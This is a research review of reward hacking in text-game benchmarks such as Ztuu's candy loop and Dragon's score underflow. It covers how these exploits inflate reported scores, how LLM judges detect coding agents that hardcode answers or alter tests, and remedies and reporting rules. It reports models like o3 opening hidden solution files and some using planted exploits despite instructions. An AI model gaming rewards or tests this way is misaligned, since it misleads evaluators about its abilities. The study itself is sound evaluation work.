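Researchers who build or modify a game can decide in advance what counts as cheating, as Çağatan and Zhao did with hidden rewards and Roth and colleagues did with planted exploits. Because they then know exactly when a model cheated, they can also measure its skill separately. Roth and colleagues report a hack-free win rate, the share of games a model wins among those it didn't hack. In games with a hidden solution file, o3 hacked in 29.1% of series but won 74% of its hack-free games, so it could clearly play without cheating. GPT-5.4 never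 opened the file and won 60%. These figures may overstate the skill of models that hack often, because the games they don't hack are probably the easier ones.

A list of planted hacks can't reveal an exploit that nobody knows about. In Ztuu, such a list would have helped only if someone had already noticed the candy bars. Hidden rewards also depend on the designer knowing what to look for. An average can still hide an exploit, as GPT-5-mini's average did in Boat Race.

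Planted exploits are most useful for testing other detectors. A researcher could add a positive-reward loop to several otherwise sound games, train agents on them and count how many loops each detector finds. Ztuu and Dragon can already serve as test cases, but two games are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can and judge whether each contains an exploit. The best available error rates for such judges come from a programming benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026). *EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and the files that test the solutions. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers directly into its program or by changing the tests. Each judge model received the problem and the agent's final program, and classified the program as a legitimate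 attempt, a hack or a shortcut that works only in some cases.

Gabor and colleagues compared seven judges on 308 submissions from two agents, Codex and Claude Code. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions.

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed hacks, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed hacks, ambiguous problems |
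|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective on clear problems. GPT-5 raised only one false alarm in 290 submissions, which is good evidence for this. The evidence that judges rarely miss a hack is much weaker. The paper reports 12 true hacks, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 11, and only four of those are on clear problems. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

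The number of missed hacks may also be an underestimate. The human reviewers looked mainly at submissions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. A hack that every method missed would probably count as a legitimate solution.

The other automatic checks had problems too. Gabor and colleagues kept some tests hidden from the agents, expecting a hack to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both. Two of its three clear hacks failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only successful programs would have missed them. An agent in a text-based game could likewise attempt an exploit without scoring highly.

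These error rates may not carry over to text-based games, where a judge has to follow a long series of commands and replies instead of reading one finished program file. The printed game of Ztuu should be easy to judge, because the repetition is obvious and the game announces every point. A 500-step game would be harder. Phan and colleagues found that models playing such games often misremember what they have already done, such as believing they picked up an object when they didn't, and a judge could make the same mistakes. A judge would probably do better if a loop detector pointed it to a few suspicious commands, so that it didn't have to read the whole transcript.

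## Can exploits be prevented without spoiling the benchmark?

Researchers can correct the game itself, change the reward during training, shorten the episodes or change how the agent learns. Only correcting the game reliably removes a known exploit such as the candy loop, but it makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The other remedies leave the game unchanged, but most either fail to stop the candy loop or penalize legitimate play.

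### Correcting the game

The obvious fix for Ztuu is to award the points for each candy bar only once, as Zork I does for entering the kitchen. In the printed game, the agent has 13 points before it starts collecting candy points, and there are four bars on the counter. If each bar is worth one point, its score of 99 would fall to 17 at most. An agent trained on the corrected game would also have a reason to leave the souvenir stand.

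Some tools for writing games already support awarding points only once. *maxScore*, a manual page for one such library, lists a function called `awardPointsOnce`. The library can also calculate a game's maximum score by adding up the points for every achievement, but only if the author states the total for any achievement that the game can award more than once. A candy bar that gives points forever has no such total, so an author trying to state one would probably notice the fault.

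Dragon needs a different fix, either in the game or in Jericho, depending on where the fault lies. If the score wraps round at −128, storing it in more bits would solve the problem and leave ordinary scores unchanged. Stopping the score at zero would also prevent the underflow, but it would change the results of agents such as DRRN, which averaged −3.7.

In Ztuu, the correction would make old and new results incomparable. MPRC-DQN scored 85.4 out of 100 on the original game, but a later agent that scored 30 out of 100 on a corrected version could easily have played better. Researchers can solve this by running the older agents again on the corrected game, as Tuyls and colleagues did with their baselines when they moved to the latest version of Jericho. That takes computing time and working copies of the older agents.

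A corrected game also needs a new name or version number. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) describe how the maintainers of this widely used collection of training environments corrected a setting in the Taxi environment that didn't behave as documented, then released the result as version 4. A corrected Ztuu could be released as a new version too, with the original still available to anyone who studies exploits.

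Jericho's version number doesn't identify which copy of a game was used, because users download the software and the games separately, as Jericho's quick-start guide explains. Two groups could run the same version of Jericho with different copies of Ztuu. PyPI, the site that distributes the software, lists Jericho 3.3.1 without release notes, so users can't tell from the listing whether any game's scoring has changed. Researchers could avoid this confusion by printing the game file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes.

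### Changing the reward during training

Researchers can also leave the game as it is and calculate a different reward outside it, since Jericho supplies the running score and the stated maximum. One option is to stop rewarding the agent once it reaches the maximum. If $c_t$ is the score just before command $t$ and $M$ is the maximum, the capped reward is

$$r_t^{\text{cap}} = \min(c_{t+1},M)-\min(c_t,M)$$

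Another option is to reward the agent only when it reaches a new highest score in the episode. If $h_t$ is the highest score so far, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{new}} = \max(0,\;c_{t+1}-h_t)$$

The table compares these rules in the three games with known loops or exploits. The Dragon row assumes that the score wraps round from −128 to 127 and that the agent's highest earlier score was 8.

| Event | Score | Ordinary reward | Capped reward | New-highest reward | Both rules together |
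|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ztuu: candy bar, command 61 | 62 → 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ztuu: candy bar in a longer game | 100 → 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zork I: canary out of the case | 47 → 46 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zork I: canary back in the case | 46 → 47 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zork I: painting into the case for the first time | 47 → 53 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dragon: underflow | −128 → 127 | 255 | 153 | 119 | 17 |

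The cap would not have affected the printed game of Ztuu, which ended on 99 points. Even with no step limit, the cap would barely weaken the agent's incentive to loop. When the agent first types "take implementeers from baby", it has 15 points and can still collect 85 before the cap. With a discount factor of 0.98, those points have a discounted value of about 41, compared with 50 for an uncapped loop. The cap therefore limits the final score, but the agent still has good reason to spend most of a 100-command game at the candy counter.

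The new-highest rule stops the agent from earning the canary point again, but it does not prevent the exploit in Ztuu. The score in the printed game of Ztuu never falls, so each candy point sets a new highest score and the agent receives the same 100 rewards as before. In Zork I, the rule would help methods that train more often on commands that earned points, because winning back lost points would no longer count.

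However, the rule doesn't give the agent a reason to leave the canary alone. The agent used to lose about 0.02 points through discounting when it took the canary out and put it back, and now it loses nothing. It also learns nothing from more serious losses, such as points deducted for a bad decision, unless it misses a later reward as well. In Dragon, the agent's score could fall to −128 without any penalty.

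This also creates a technical problem, because the reward now depends on the highest score so far, which the game text may not reveal. Putting the painting in the case earns 6 points the first time and nothing after that, even if the room looks the same. To keep these rewards from seeming contradictory, researchers would need to add the current and highest scores to the agent's input.

Together, the two rules limit the total reward in an episode to the stated maximum minus the starting score. In Dragon, this reduces the reward for the underflow from 255 to 17, even if nobody knows about the bug. But unlike potential-based shaping, these rules can change which strategy is best, and they would hide legitimate points in a game whose stated maximum is too low.

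A third option is to reward each command only once in each room. The agent in Ztuu earned its candy points with six different commands, so the printed playthrough would score 19 points instead of 99. But an agent trained under this rule could look for more wordings, and the parser evidently accepts some strange ones. The rule would also withhold reward for ordinary play in Zork I if a player typed "put all in case" after each trip for treasure.

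### Shortening the episode

A shorter step limit reduces what any loop can earn. If the printed game of Ztuu had stopped after 50 commands, the agent would have finished with 52 points instead of 99, though 39 of those 52 would still have come from the candy counter. A 50-command limit is also too short for the walkthroughs, which take 84 commands in Ztuu and 400 in Zork I. In Zork III, where rewards are 39 steps apart on average, it would leave time for about one reward.

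Setting each game's step limit to the length of its walkthrough wouldn't solve the problem either, since the agent in Ztuu had 85 points after 84 commands. A step limit can't separate the exploit from normal play when both earn points at about the same rate.

### Penalizing repetition

The learner could instead lose points whenever it repeats itself. The penalty would have to exceed one point per command to cancel the gain from a candy bar. That is very large in a game like Zork III, where eight repetitions would take away more than the 7 points available in the whole game.

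Some games also require repetition. A player may need to hit a troll several times or wait for a character to arrive. With a penalty of 1.5 points per repeat, an agent that struck six identical blows would lose 7.5 points, because the last five are repeats. An agent that hadn't yet discovered what lies beyond the troll would learn to avoid the fight.

A narrower penalty is easier to evade. If it applied only to typing the same command twice in a row, the agent in Ztuu could alternate between "take implementeers from baby" and "lower implementeers" and probably earn a point each time. A penalty for returning to an earlier situation would apply to this loop, but also to a player who walks back out of a dead end.

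### Rewarding new situations

Another approach is to reward the agent for finding something new. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté et al., 2018) tests two such bonuses in Coin Collector, a set of simple games in which the player must find a coin at the far end of a chain of rooms. The easy games have no dead ends, the medium ones have one beside each room on the path, and the hard ones have two. The shortest solution takes 5 to 30 steps, depending on the game.

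The first bonus depends on how often the agent has seen a text $o$ since training began:

$$r^{+}(o)=\beta\,n(o)^{-1/3}$$

Here $n(o)$ is the number of times the agent has seen observation $o$, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the size of the bonus. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so the bonus falls to 0.5 the eighth time the agent sees an observation and to 0.1 the thousandth time.

The second is an episodic bonus, which gives the agent $\beta$ only the first time it sees a text in each episode. Yuan and colleagues count texts rather than pairs of text and command, because most commands in these games do nothing and counting pairs would reward the agent for trying each of them.

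Without a bonus, the agents failed to learn even simple games. The fading bonus helped somewhat, but less as the games got harder, while the episodic bonus remained very helpful. After training on 500 hard games with the episodic bonus, one agent solved unseen hard games almost perfectly with the bonus switched off. It had learned to back out of dead ends and otherwise try the exits in anti-clockwise order. This strategy requires remembering only the previous command, and it works because the maps contain no circular routes.

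These results are good evidence that an episodic bonus reduces aimless wandering, but they don't show that it prevents exploits. The coin is the only reward in the game and collecting it ends the episode, so the agent never has to choose between exploring and repeating a loop that gives points.

In Ztuu, a bonus of 1 would be too small. A candy bar gives one point per command, so exploring would earn as many points as the loop only if every command led to something new. A bonus of 10 would make longer detours worthwhile, but it would be larger than any reward in the printed game. It may also only postpone the loop, because the agent would eventually run out of new situations nearby and the candy bars would still give points.

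A penalty for returning to earlier situations has the same weakness. In an episode of fixed length, losing $\beta$ points for each familiar situation is equivalent to gaining $\beta$ for each new one, because the two totals always differ by the same amount. Once everything nearby is familiar, every command incurs the penalty, and the candy bar still earns its point. The two approaches differ when the agent can end the episode early, because a penalty can make dying attractive, as the per-step penalty did for the language models that learned to drown in Island Navigation.

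The bonus can also distort how the agent plays. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) compares two of Yuan and colleagues' agents, both trained with the episodic bonus, with Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising situations and explores from there. In hard Coin Collector games, Go-Explore found the shortest solution, 30 steps, while the other two agents averaged 38 and 42. The bonus may partly explain the longer solutions, because it also rewards visits to dead ends. Osborne and colleagues object that such a bonus leads the agent to search for unseen states instead of understanding the game's context.

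In a game with movable objects, an agent could collect bonuses by rearranging them. Three objects can lie in four rooms in 64 ways, and most of these arrangements are irrelevant to the plot. If the text includes a move counter, every text is new and the agent gets a bonus for doing anything. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) describes this problem for episodic counts in general and considers counting only selected features, such as the agent's position. In Ztuu, a bonus for new locations would not reward the agent for moving candy bars around, but somebody has to choose the right features for each game.

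### Preferring shorter games

XTX's preference for short games is a milder safeguard against wasted commands. Among past games with the same score, it picks one to imitate with probability

$$P(\tau\mid u)\propto\exp\left(-\beta_2\,\frac{l_\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a game with score $u$, $l_\tau$ is its length, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. The number $\beta_2$ sets how strongly XTX prefers short games. Suppose that one game reaches 47 points in 30 commands and another takes 50 because the player keeps handling the canary. Even with $\beta_2$ set to 1, XTX would choose the shorter game 88% of the time.

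This doesn't prevent the candy loop, where every extra round raises the score. Ranking games by points per command wouldn't work well either. In the printed game of Ztuu, that rate is 1.44 after nine commands and 0.99 after 100, so an agent would do best to stop right after unmasking the salesman. The walkthrough finishes the game, but its rate is only 1.19.

To avoid getting stuck, XTX also gives its exploration policy a weight of $1/(2T)$ for each command while it imitates past games, where $T$ is the step limit. With a limit of 100, about one command in 200 comes from that policy. When Tuyls and colleagues removed this mixture, XTX got completely stuck in Zork I, although it did slightly better in two other games. An occasional unusual command can thus break a repetitive loop that earns no reward, but an agent that has learned the candy loop can return to it.

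### Is the exploit the agent's fault?

The agent in Ztuu arguably did nothing wrong, since Guo and colleagues trained it to increase the score and it did. OpenAI likewise blamed the reward when it titled its account of the circling boat *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. A comparison with Zork I supports this view. The same kind of agent repeatedly handles treasure there but gains nothing from it, because the scoring is sound.

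Part of the disagreement comes from using the score for two purposes. Hausknecht and colleagues use it both as the agent's reward and as a measure of "overall progress towards story completion". The agent's 99 points in Ztuu are a valid result for reward maximization, but they badly overstate its progress, since it hardly gets beyond the opening.

The defence is weaker for language models that receive instructions in words. Cui and colleagues asked their models to finish the game with the highest score, so a model that stayed at the candy counter would be ignoring half of its task. Some of the models that Roth and colleagues tested used planted exploits even after being told not to. In such cases, the agent shares the blame, because the researchers told it more about what they wanted than the score reflects.

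For agents that learn only from the score, whether to fix the game or the agent depends on the type of loop. If a loop gives points, researchers should correct the game, because a change to the learner has to work against a reward that the agent is supposed to pursue. The score gives no reason to continue the canary loop or the walk between two rooms, so these are faults in the agent, and better exploration or memory is the right remedy.

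Researchers can't correct an exploit they haven't found, so for games without a known fault, combining the cap with the new-highest rule is a reasonable precaution, provided that the agent can see the scores it needs. Hausknecht and colleagues encourage researchers to report which of Jericho's handicaps they use, and changes to the reward should be reported too. An agent that avoids the candy loop may well score below MPRC-DQN's 85.4 on the original Ztuu even if it gets further in the story, so researchers who adopt a correction should report a measure of progress alongside the original score.

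## How do exploits change reported scores and comparisons?

An exploit that raises an agent's normalized score in one game by $d$ raises its average over $N$ games by $d/N$. The candy loop in Ztuu probably added about 2 percentage points to MPRC-DQN's average, because Guo and colleagues used 33 games and the agent stayed below the game's maximum score. The underflow in Dragon could have added about 30 percentage points to XTX's average, because Tuyls and colleagues used only 12 games and XTX scored almost four times Dragon's maximum.

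Both papers report every agent's score in every game. The recalculated figures below use those rounded scores, so they can differ from the published averages by about a tenth of a point.

### XTX's lead with and without Dragon

Tuyls and colleagues report an average normalized score of 56.3% for XTX and 29.5% for DRRN, a lead of 27 points. Their definition of this average includes no cap, so XTX should have 387% in Dragon and 80.1% overall. The published figure comes out only if Dragon counts as 100%. XTX's normalized scores in the other 11 games add up to 5.749, so the average is

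$$\frac{5.749+1}{12}\approx 56.2\%$$

DRRN scored −3.7 points in Dragon, or −14.8% of the maximum. Averaging its scores gives the published figure only if this one stays negative, since counting it as zero would give 30.7%. Tuyls and colleagues therefore seem to have capped high scores without raising negative ones to zero.

Two other numbers in the paper support this. The paper lists XTX's lead over the best other agent in Dragon as 0%, although XTX averaged 96.7 there and XTX-Uniform averaged 40.7. It also reports a standard deviation of 28.1 points for XTX's scores across games, which is exactly what the capped scores give. The uncapped scores would give about 96.

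The table shows how the comparison changes with the treatment of Dragon. All figures are recalculated:

| Treatment of Dragon | XTX | XTX-Uniform | DRRN | XTX's lead over DRRN | XTX's lead over XTX-Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 80.1% | 54.4% | 29.5% | 50.7 | 25.8 |
| Cap at 100%, keep negative scores | 56.2% | 49.1% | 29.5% | 26.8 | 7.1 |
| Limit to between 0% and 100% | 56.2% | 49.1% | 30.7% | 25.5 | 7.1 |
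| Leave Dragon out | 52.3% | 44.5% | 33.5% | 18.8 | 7.8 |

Capping scores at each game's maximum prevents the worst distortion, but XTX's lead over DRRN still falls from 27 points to 19 when Dragon is excluded. XTX exploited a bug in Dragon and gets the maximum score under the cap, while DRRN's score is negative. Dragon supplies 9.6 of the 26.8 points in XTX's lead. Excluding Dragon hardly changes XTX's lead over XTX-Uniform, because both agents exceed the game's maximum and the cap gives them the same score.

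Leaving out Dragon changes the order of the weaker agents but not XTX's first place, because XTX has the highest average in each of the other 11 games. The published averages, which include Dragon, are 29.7% for RC-DQN, 29.5% for DRRN and 28.4% for INV-DY. Without Dragon, they are 33.5% for DRRN, 31.9% for INV-DY and 31.2% for RC-DQN. RC-DQN, the only one of the three with a positive average in Dragon, drops from first to last among them. With three runs per game, differences this small are weak evidence for ranking the agents in either order.

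The exploit can even lower a summary figure. Tuyls and colleagues report that XTX beats the best other agent by an average of 5.8 points per game, which includes a zero for Dragon. The average would be 6.3 without Dragon and about 24 with Dragon's raw scores.

Dragon also complicates a comparison in the paper's abstract, which gives XTX's lead over earlier methods as 27% in deterministic games and 11% in stochastic ones, where the same command can have different results. The second figure covers only five games. Tuyls and colleagues say they left out Dragon because the baseline agents had memory problems there. On the deterministic versions of the same five games, XTX leads RC-DQN by 18 points, so slightly more than half of the apparent drop from 27 to 11 comes from the change of games rather than randomness.

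### Ztuu among 33 games

Guo and colleagues leave Ztuu out of their list of most improved games because of the reward loops, but they still count it as a win for their agent. It must also be among the 17 improved games they sort by difficulty, because the games don't add up to 17 without it.

Excluding Ztuu barely changes the win count. MPRC-DQN matched or beat all other agents in 21 of 33 games (64%), or 20 of 32 (62.5%) without Ztuu. If RC-DQN's wins are included, the total goes from 25 of 33 to 24 of 32. MPRC-DQN's 21 wins include five games in which every learning agent had the same score. Guo and colleagues note that outside those five, MPRC-DQN has more than three times as many wins as the best baseline, DRRN (16 to 5). Without Ztuu, it has exactly three times as many (15 to 5).

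A win count is robust because it doesn't depend on the size of each win. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of how much better an agent is, and it counts wins by exploit and wins by good play equally.

Guo and colleagues also divide each agent's score by the walkthrough's score after 100 commands, cap the ratio at 100% and average it over games. They report 28.5% for MPRC-DQN and 17.8% for DRRN. Recomputing from the printed scores gives 28.1% for MPRC-DQN, a small difference that remains unexplained. It reproduces DRRN's 17.8% only if DRRN's negative score in Dragon counts as zero, the opposite of what Tuyls and colleagues did. Without Ztuu, the recomputed averages are 26.3% and 17.7%, and MPRC-DQN's lead falls from 10.3 percentage points to 8.7.

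So the main result still holds. But the cap did not correct for the exploit in Ztuu, because the score of 85.4 is below that game's maximum. It changed only the Zork III score, where MPRC-DQN scored more than the walkthrough had by that stage.

### Choosing how to treat an exploited score

None of these treatments is right for every purpose. A raw score accurately records what the agent earned, and it should stay in the table of individual games. But a single raw score can have a disproportionate effect on an average. For example, XTX's 387% on Dragon is two thirds as large as its scores on the other 11 games combined.

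A footnote about an exploit warns people who read the table, but it doesn't change the average, which is the number other people quote. Capping each game's score at the maximum limits the distortion from any one game to $1/N$ of the total, where $N$ is the number of games. However, it also records an exploit as a perfect score, even though the agent may have solved very little of the game.

The reported score also depends on whether evaluators cap scores before or after averaging them. Suppose an agent scores 126 in a third of its games of Dragon and 0 in the rest. Its average is 42, so it gets 100% if the evaluators cap the average at 25 points. If they cap each game at 25 first, the average is 8.3 and the agent gets 33%. Tuyls and colleagues probably capped after averaging, because they give XTX-Uniform 100% for an average of 40.7.

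Limiting scores at both ends treats high and low outliers alike, but it hides real failures. In a chart that compares versions of XTX, Tuyls and colleagues limit scores in the game Dragon to between 0 and 1, so an agent that loses points looks the same as one that does nothing.

Leaving an exploited game out of the average avoids having to decide what score the exploit should get. It also discards the scores of agents that played the game properly, and researchers who choose which games to drop after seeing the results could favour their own agent, even unintentionally. The fairest approach is to drop the game for every agent and also report the average with the game included.

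A more thorough option is to replace the score. *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for language-model agents, gives each Jericho game a new written goal with at most 15 subgoals, labelled by a graduate student. As with the checkpoints that Phan and colleagues use, agents can't gain by repeating a subgoal if each counts only once. The paper's stated reason for the new goals is uniformity with its other tasks, not preventing exploits. The new results aren't comparable with Jericho scores.

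### Ztuu in later papers

Ztuu continued to appear in results tables after Guo and colleagues described its loops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SHA-KG, an agent that organises what it has read into a network of facts about places and objects. SHA-KG averaged 25.2 in Ztuu over five runs, the highest score among the five agents in the paper's table. Xu, Fang and colleagues took the other agents' scores, including DRRN's 21.6 and KG-A2C's 9.2, from earlier papers.

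Xu and colleagues also use Ztuu to illustrate how their agent reasons. In their example, the agent types "lower implement" and receives a positive reward. "Implement" is presumably short for "implementeers", which would make this the same command that MPRC-DQN repeated at the candy counter. The word also appears in the room description, the game's last reply and the agent's previous command, so the agent had evidently just typed another command about the same candy.

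Xu and colleagues present this example as evidence that the agent's reasoning helps it choose rewarding commands, and they don't mention a loop when discussing it. A single step isn't enough to tell how often the agent repeated the command, and an average over five runs could come from one run that looped and four that didn't. Still, the example makes it likely that SHA-KG's score of 25.2 includes at least some candy points.

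In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, the paper that introduced HEX-RL, several of the Ztuu scores are different:

| Agent | Ztuu average in earlier papers | Ztuu average in the HEX-RL paper | Best Ztuu score in the HEX-RL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDQN | 4.9 | 4.9 | Not listed |
| DRRN | 21.6 | 21.6 | Not listed |
| KG-A2C | 9.2 | 5 | 5 |
| SHA-KG | 25.2 | 5 | 25 |
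| MPRC-DQN | 85.4 | Not listed | Not listed |
| HEX-RL | None | 5.1 | 9 |

KG-A2C's averages in the other eight games match the earlier figures, so only its Ztuu average changed. For SHA-KG, the best scores match the averages that Xu and colleagues published in seven of the eight games shared by the two papers. In the eighth, Temple, the "best" score of 6.9 is impossible because it is lower than the average of 7.9. Averages seem to have been entered in the column for best scores. A reader relying on this table would think that 25 points was SHA-KG's best score in Ztuu, when Xu and colleagues reported it as the average.

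Older baseline scores can contain other errors when later papers repeat them. The HEX-RL paper lists DRRN's Zork I score as 24.6, but the original results list it as 32.6.

HEX-RL missed the candy loop in Ztuu and looks much worse than it should as a result, because its reported average covers only nine games. HEX-RL leads DRRN by 28.2% to 25.5%. Without Ztuu, the figures are 31.1% and 26.0%, and the lead nearly doubles. If MPRC-DQN had been in the table, it would have led HEX-RL by 40.3% to 28.2%. Without Ztuu, that lead would shrink from 12 points to under 4. The HEX-RL paper doesn't cite Guo and colleagues, and nothing in its tables shows whether the researchers knew about the loop.

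Some papers don't test on Ztuu. *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares three versions of its agent on eight Jericho games, which include neither Ztuu nor Dragon. The absence of an exploited game isn't evidence that anyone left it out on purpose, because a short list of games can have many other explanations, such as the computing power available or the choice of earlier papers to compare with.

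More recent work still includes Ztuu. Cui and colleagues include it in their 54-game suite for language models, and *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on five games, including Ztuu. The agent in that paper learns from recorded games instead of playing during training. To make the recordings, the researchers follow each game's walkthrough and branch off at every 5% of its length to type 100 random commands.

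This makes a Ztuu score harder to interpret. An agent trained on the walkthrough could reach 100 points by imitating it, so a score of 85 might reflect good play, whereas MPRC-DQN's 85 came from a loop. The random commands could also include some at the candy counter. The training method rates recorded games by the points they earn, so any extra candy points would raise a recording's rating. Readers could distinguish good play from looping only with a transcript or a measure of progress.

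### Medians, interquartile means and performance profiles

The median and the interquartile mean are less sensitive to a single extreme score than the ordinary average is. The median is the middle score, or with 12 games, the midpoint between the sixth and seventh scores in ranked order. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With one score for each of the 12 games, it discards three at each end.

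In an appendix, Tuyls and colleagues provide summary measures with confidence intervals and performance profiles, following a method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2021. The calculation below is simpler, because it uses each agent's average in each game and not its separate runs. It shows XTX's lead over DRRN in percentage points:

| Measure | Dragon uncapped | Dragon capped at 100% | Without Dragon |
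|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.7 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| Median | 38.3 | 38.3 | 32.9 |
| Interquartile mean | 34.3 | 34.3 | 27.5 |

(A quarter of 11 games is 2.75, so in the bottom right figure two of the games for each agent count only in part.)

The cap lowers XTX's Dragon score from 387% to 100%, but the median and interquartile mean stay the same because Dragon is still one of XTX's highest scores. Neither statistic removes the exploit's effect, since Dragon still takes a place at the top of XTX's list. XTX's median is 56.3% with Dragon and 52.5% without it. Dragon is at the bottom of DRRN's list, and DRRN's median is 18.0% with it and 19.6% without it.

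These measures have a drawback when there are few games. XTX's median over 12 games depends entirely on its scores in Ludicorp and Zork III, so it wouldn't change if XTX improved greatly in Zork I. XTX's lead over DRRN is also larger by the median than by the capped mean, so a robust measure doesn't necessarily give a smaller lead. Ztuu's inflated score looks like an ordinary good one, so the median offers no special protection against it.

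A performance profile shows the whole range. For every threshold $\tau$ (tau), it gives the share of scores above that threshold:

$$F(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of scores above }\tau}{\text{total number of scores}}$$

XTX's average score is above 50% in 7 of 12 games, or 6 of 11 without Dragon. DRRN's is above 50% in 3 games with or without Dragon. Dragon, the exploited game, adds one twelfth to XTX's curve at every threshold up to 387%, so the curve has a long flat tail beyond 100% if the evaluators don't cap the scores. The tail is a clear sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't appear if scores are capped or if the exploit stays below the maximum score, as in Ztuu.

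### Average scores and best episodes

Papers on Jericho often report both an average score and a best score for each game. According to Osborne and colleagues, researchers usually calculate the average from five agents with different random seeds.

The average score reflects how the agent usually plays at the end of training, including its random commands. The best score needs only one good episode, which the agent may never repeat. Leaving out Dragon, XTX averages 52.3% and its best scores average 60.7%. For DRRN the figures are 33.5% and 50.3%. XTX leads by 19 points on average scores but only 10 on best scores, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from repeating good games rather than finding them.

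A single underflow is enough to put 127 in the best-score column, where it counts as 508%. The average score also depends on how often the agent triggers the bug and how many points it loses afterwards. Without a cap, XTX's best scores would average 98.0% over the 12 games, and a careless reader might conclude that XTX had nearly finished the benchmark.

A large gap between an agent's best and average scores can help show whether the agent depends on a rare event. It isn't a test for exploits, since DRRN has a large gap in Zork III, with a best score of 4.3 and an average of 0.3.

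### Matching the denominator to the step limit

A step limit can put a game's full maximum out of reach, so the number that evaluators divide by matters too. Cui and colleagues list how much of each maximum the walkthrough collects within different limits:

| Game | 50 commands | 100 commands | 200 commands | 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afflicted | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adventureland | 21% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
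| Adventure | 26.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Ballyhoo | 15% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Anchorhead | 5% | 11% | 29% | 64% |

With a limit of 100 commands, an agent that followed the walkthrough exactly would get 11% of the maximum score in Anchorhead and 100% in Afflicted. Averaging scores as percentages of each game's full maximum therefore gives most of the weight to short games, including Ztuu.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference in Guo and colleagues' results. MPRC-DQN's score is 28.1% when measured against the walkthrough's score at 100 commands, but 17.0% when measured against the full maxima. Its score on Ztuu is 85.4% either way, because that game's walkthrough finishes within 100 commands, while its scores on longer games are lower against the full maxima. As a result, Ztuu accounts for about a third of MPRC-DQN's lead over DRRN with the full maxima and less than a fifth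 with the 100-command reference.

The walkthrough's score is a better denominator, but it has problems too. One is the late points in the Zork III walkthrough, and another is the points that players have at the start of a game. Guo and colleagues list 113 points for the Adventure walkthrough after 100 commands, while Cui and colleagues report 42.6%, which equals 149 points. The difference is the 36 points that every player starts with. If Guo and colleagues left those points out of the walkthrough's score but kept them in the agents' scores, an agent that gained no points in Adventure would get 32%.

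XTX's step limit grows during training, so no fixed point of comparison suits it. For an agent like this, researchers could report the final limit in each game and compare the agent's score with the walkthrough's score after the same number of commands.

### The same problem in METR's time horizons

The way evaluators score exploits also affects results outside text-based games. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

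The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. For XTX, by comparison, the choice of treatment changes the average from 52.3% to 80.1%. Researchers can also leave Dragon out and still have 11 games with no reported exploits. But if a model cheats on tasks throughout a test, removing those tasks could leave too few to measure what it can do, and the removed tasks may well be the hardest ones.

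### A reporting standard

Most of the confusion in these cases would disappear if papers on text-based games followed a few rules:

1. Print every agent's raw score in every game, including the exploited ones. The recalculations above would have been impossible otherwise.
2. Describe the exploit in the main text, with the commands that trigger it and the share of episodes in which each agent used it. A footnote about an underflow leaves other researchers unable to check for it.
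3. Give the average with and without the exploited game, for all agents. If the game stays in, say whether the average has an upper or lower limit and whether the limit applies to single episodes or to their average.
4. State the step limit and the denominator, and treat starting points the same way for the agent and the reference.
5. Mark which baseline scores are new and which come from earlier papers, and keep averages and best scores in separate columns.
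6. Give a reason for leaving out any game that the papers under comparison included.

A paper can follow the third rule in one sentence, such as "XTX averages 52.3% over 11 games without Dragon, where it exploits a bug, or 56.2% over 12 games if Dragon counts as 100%."
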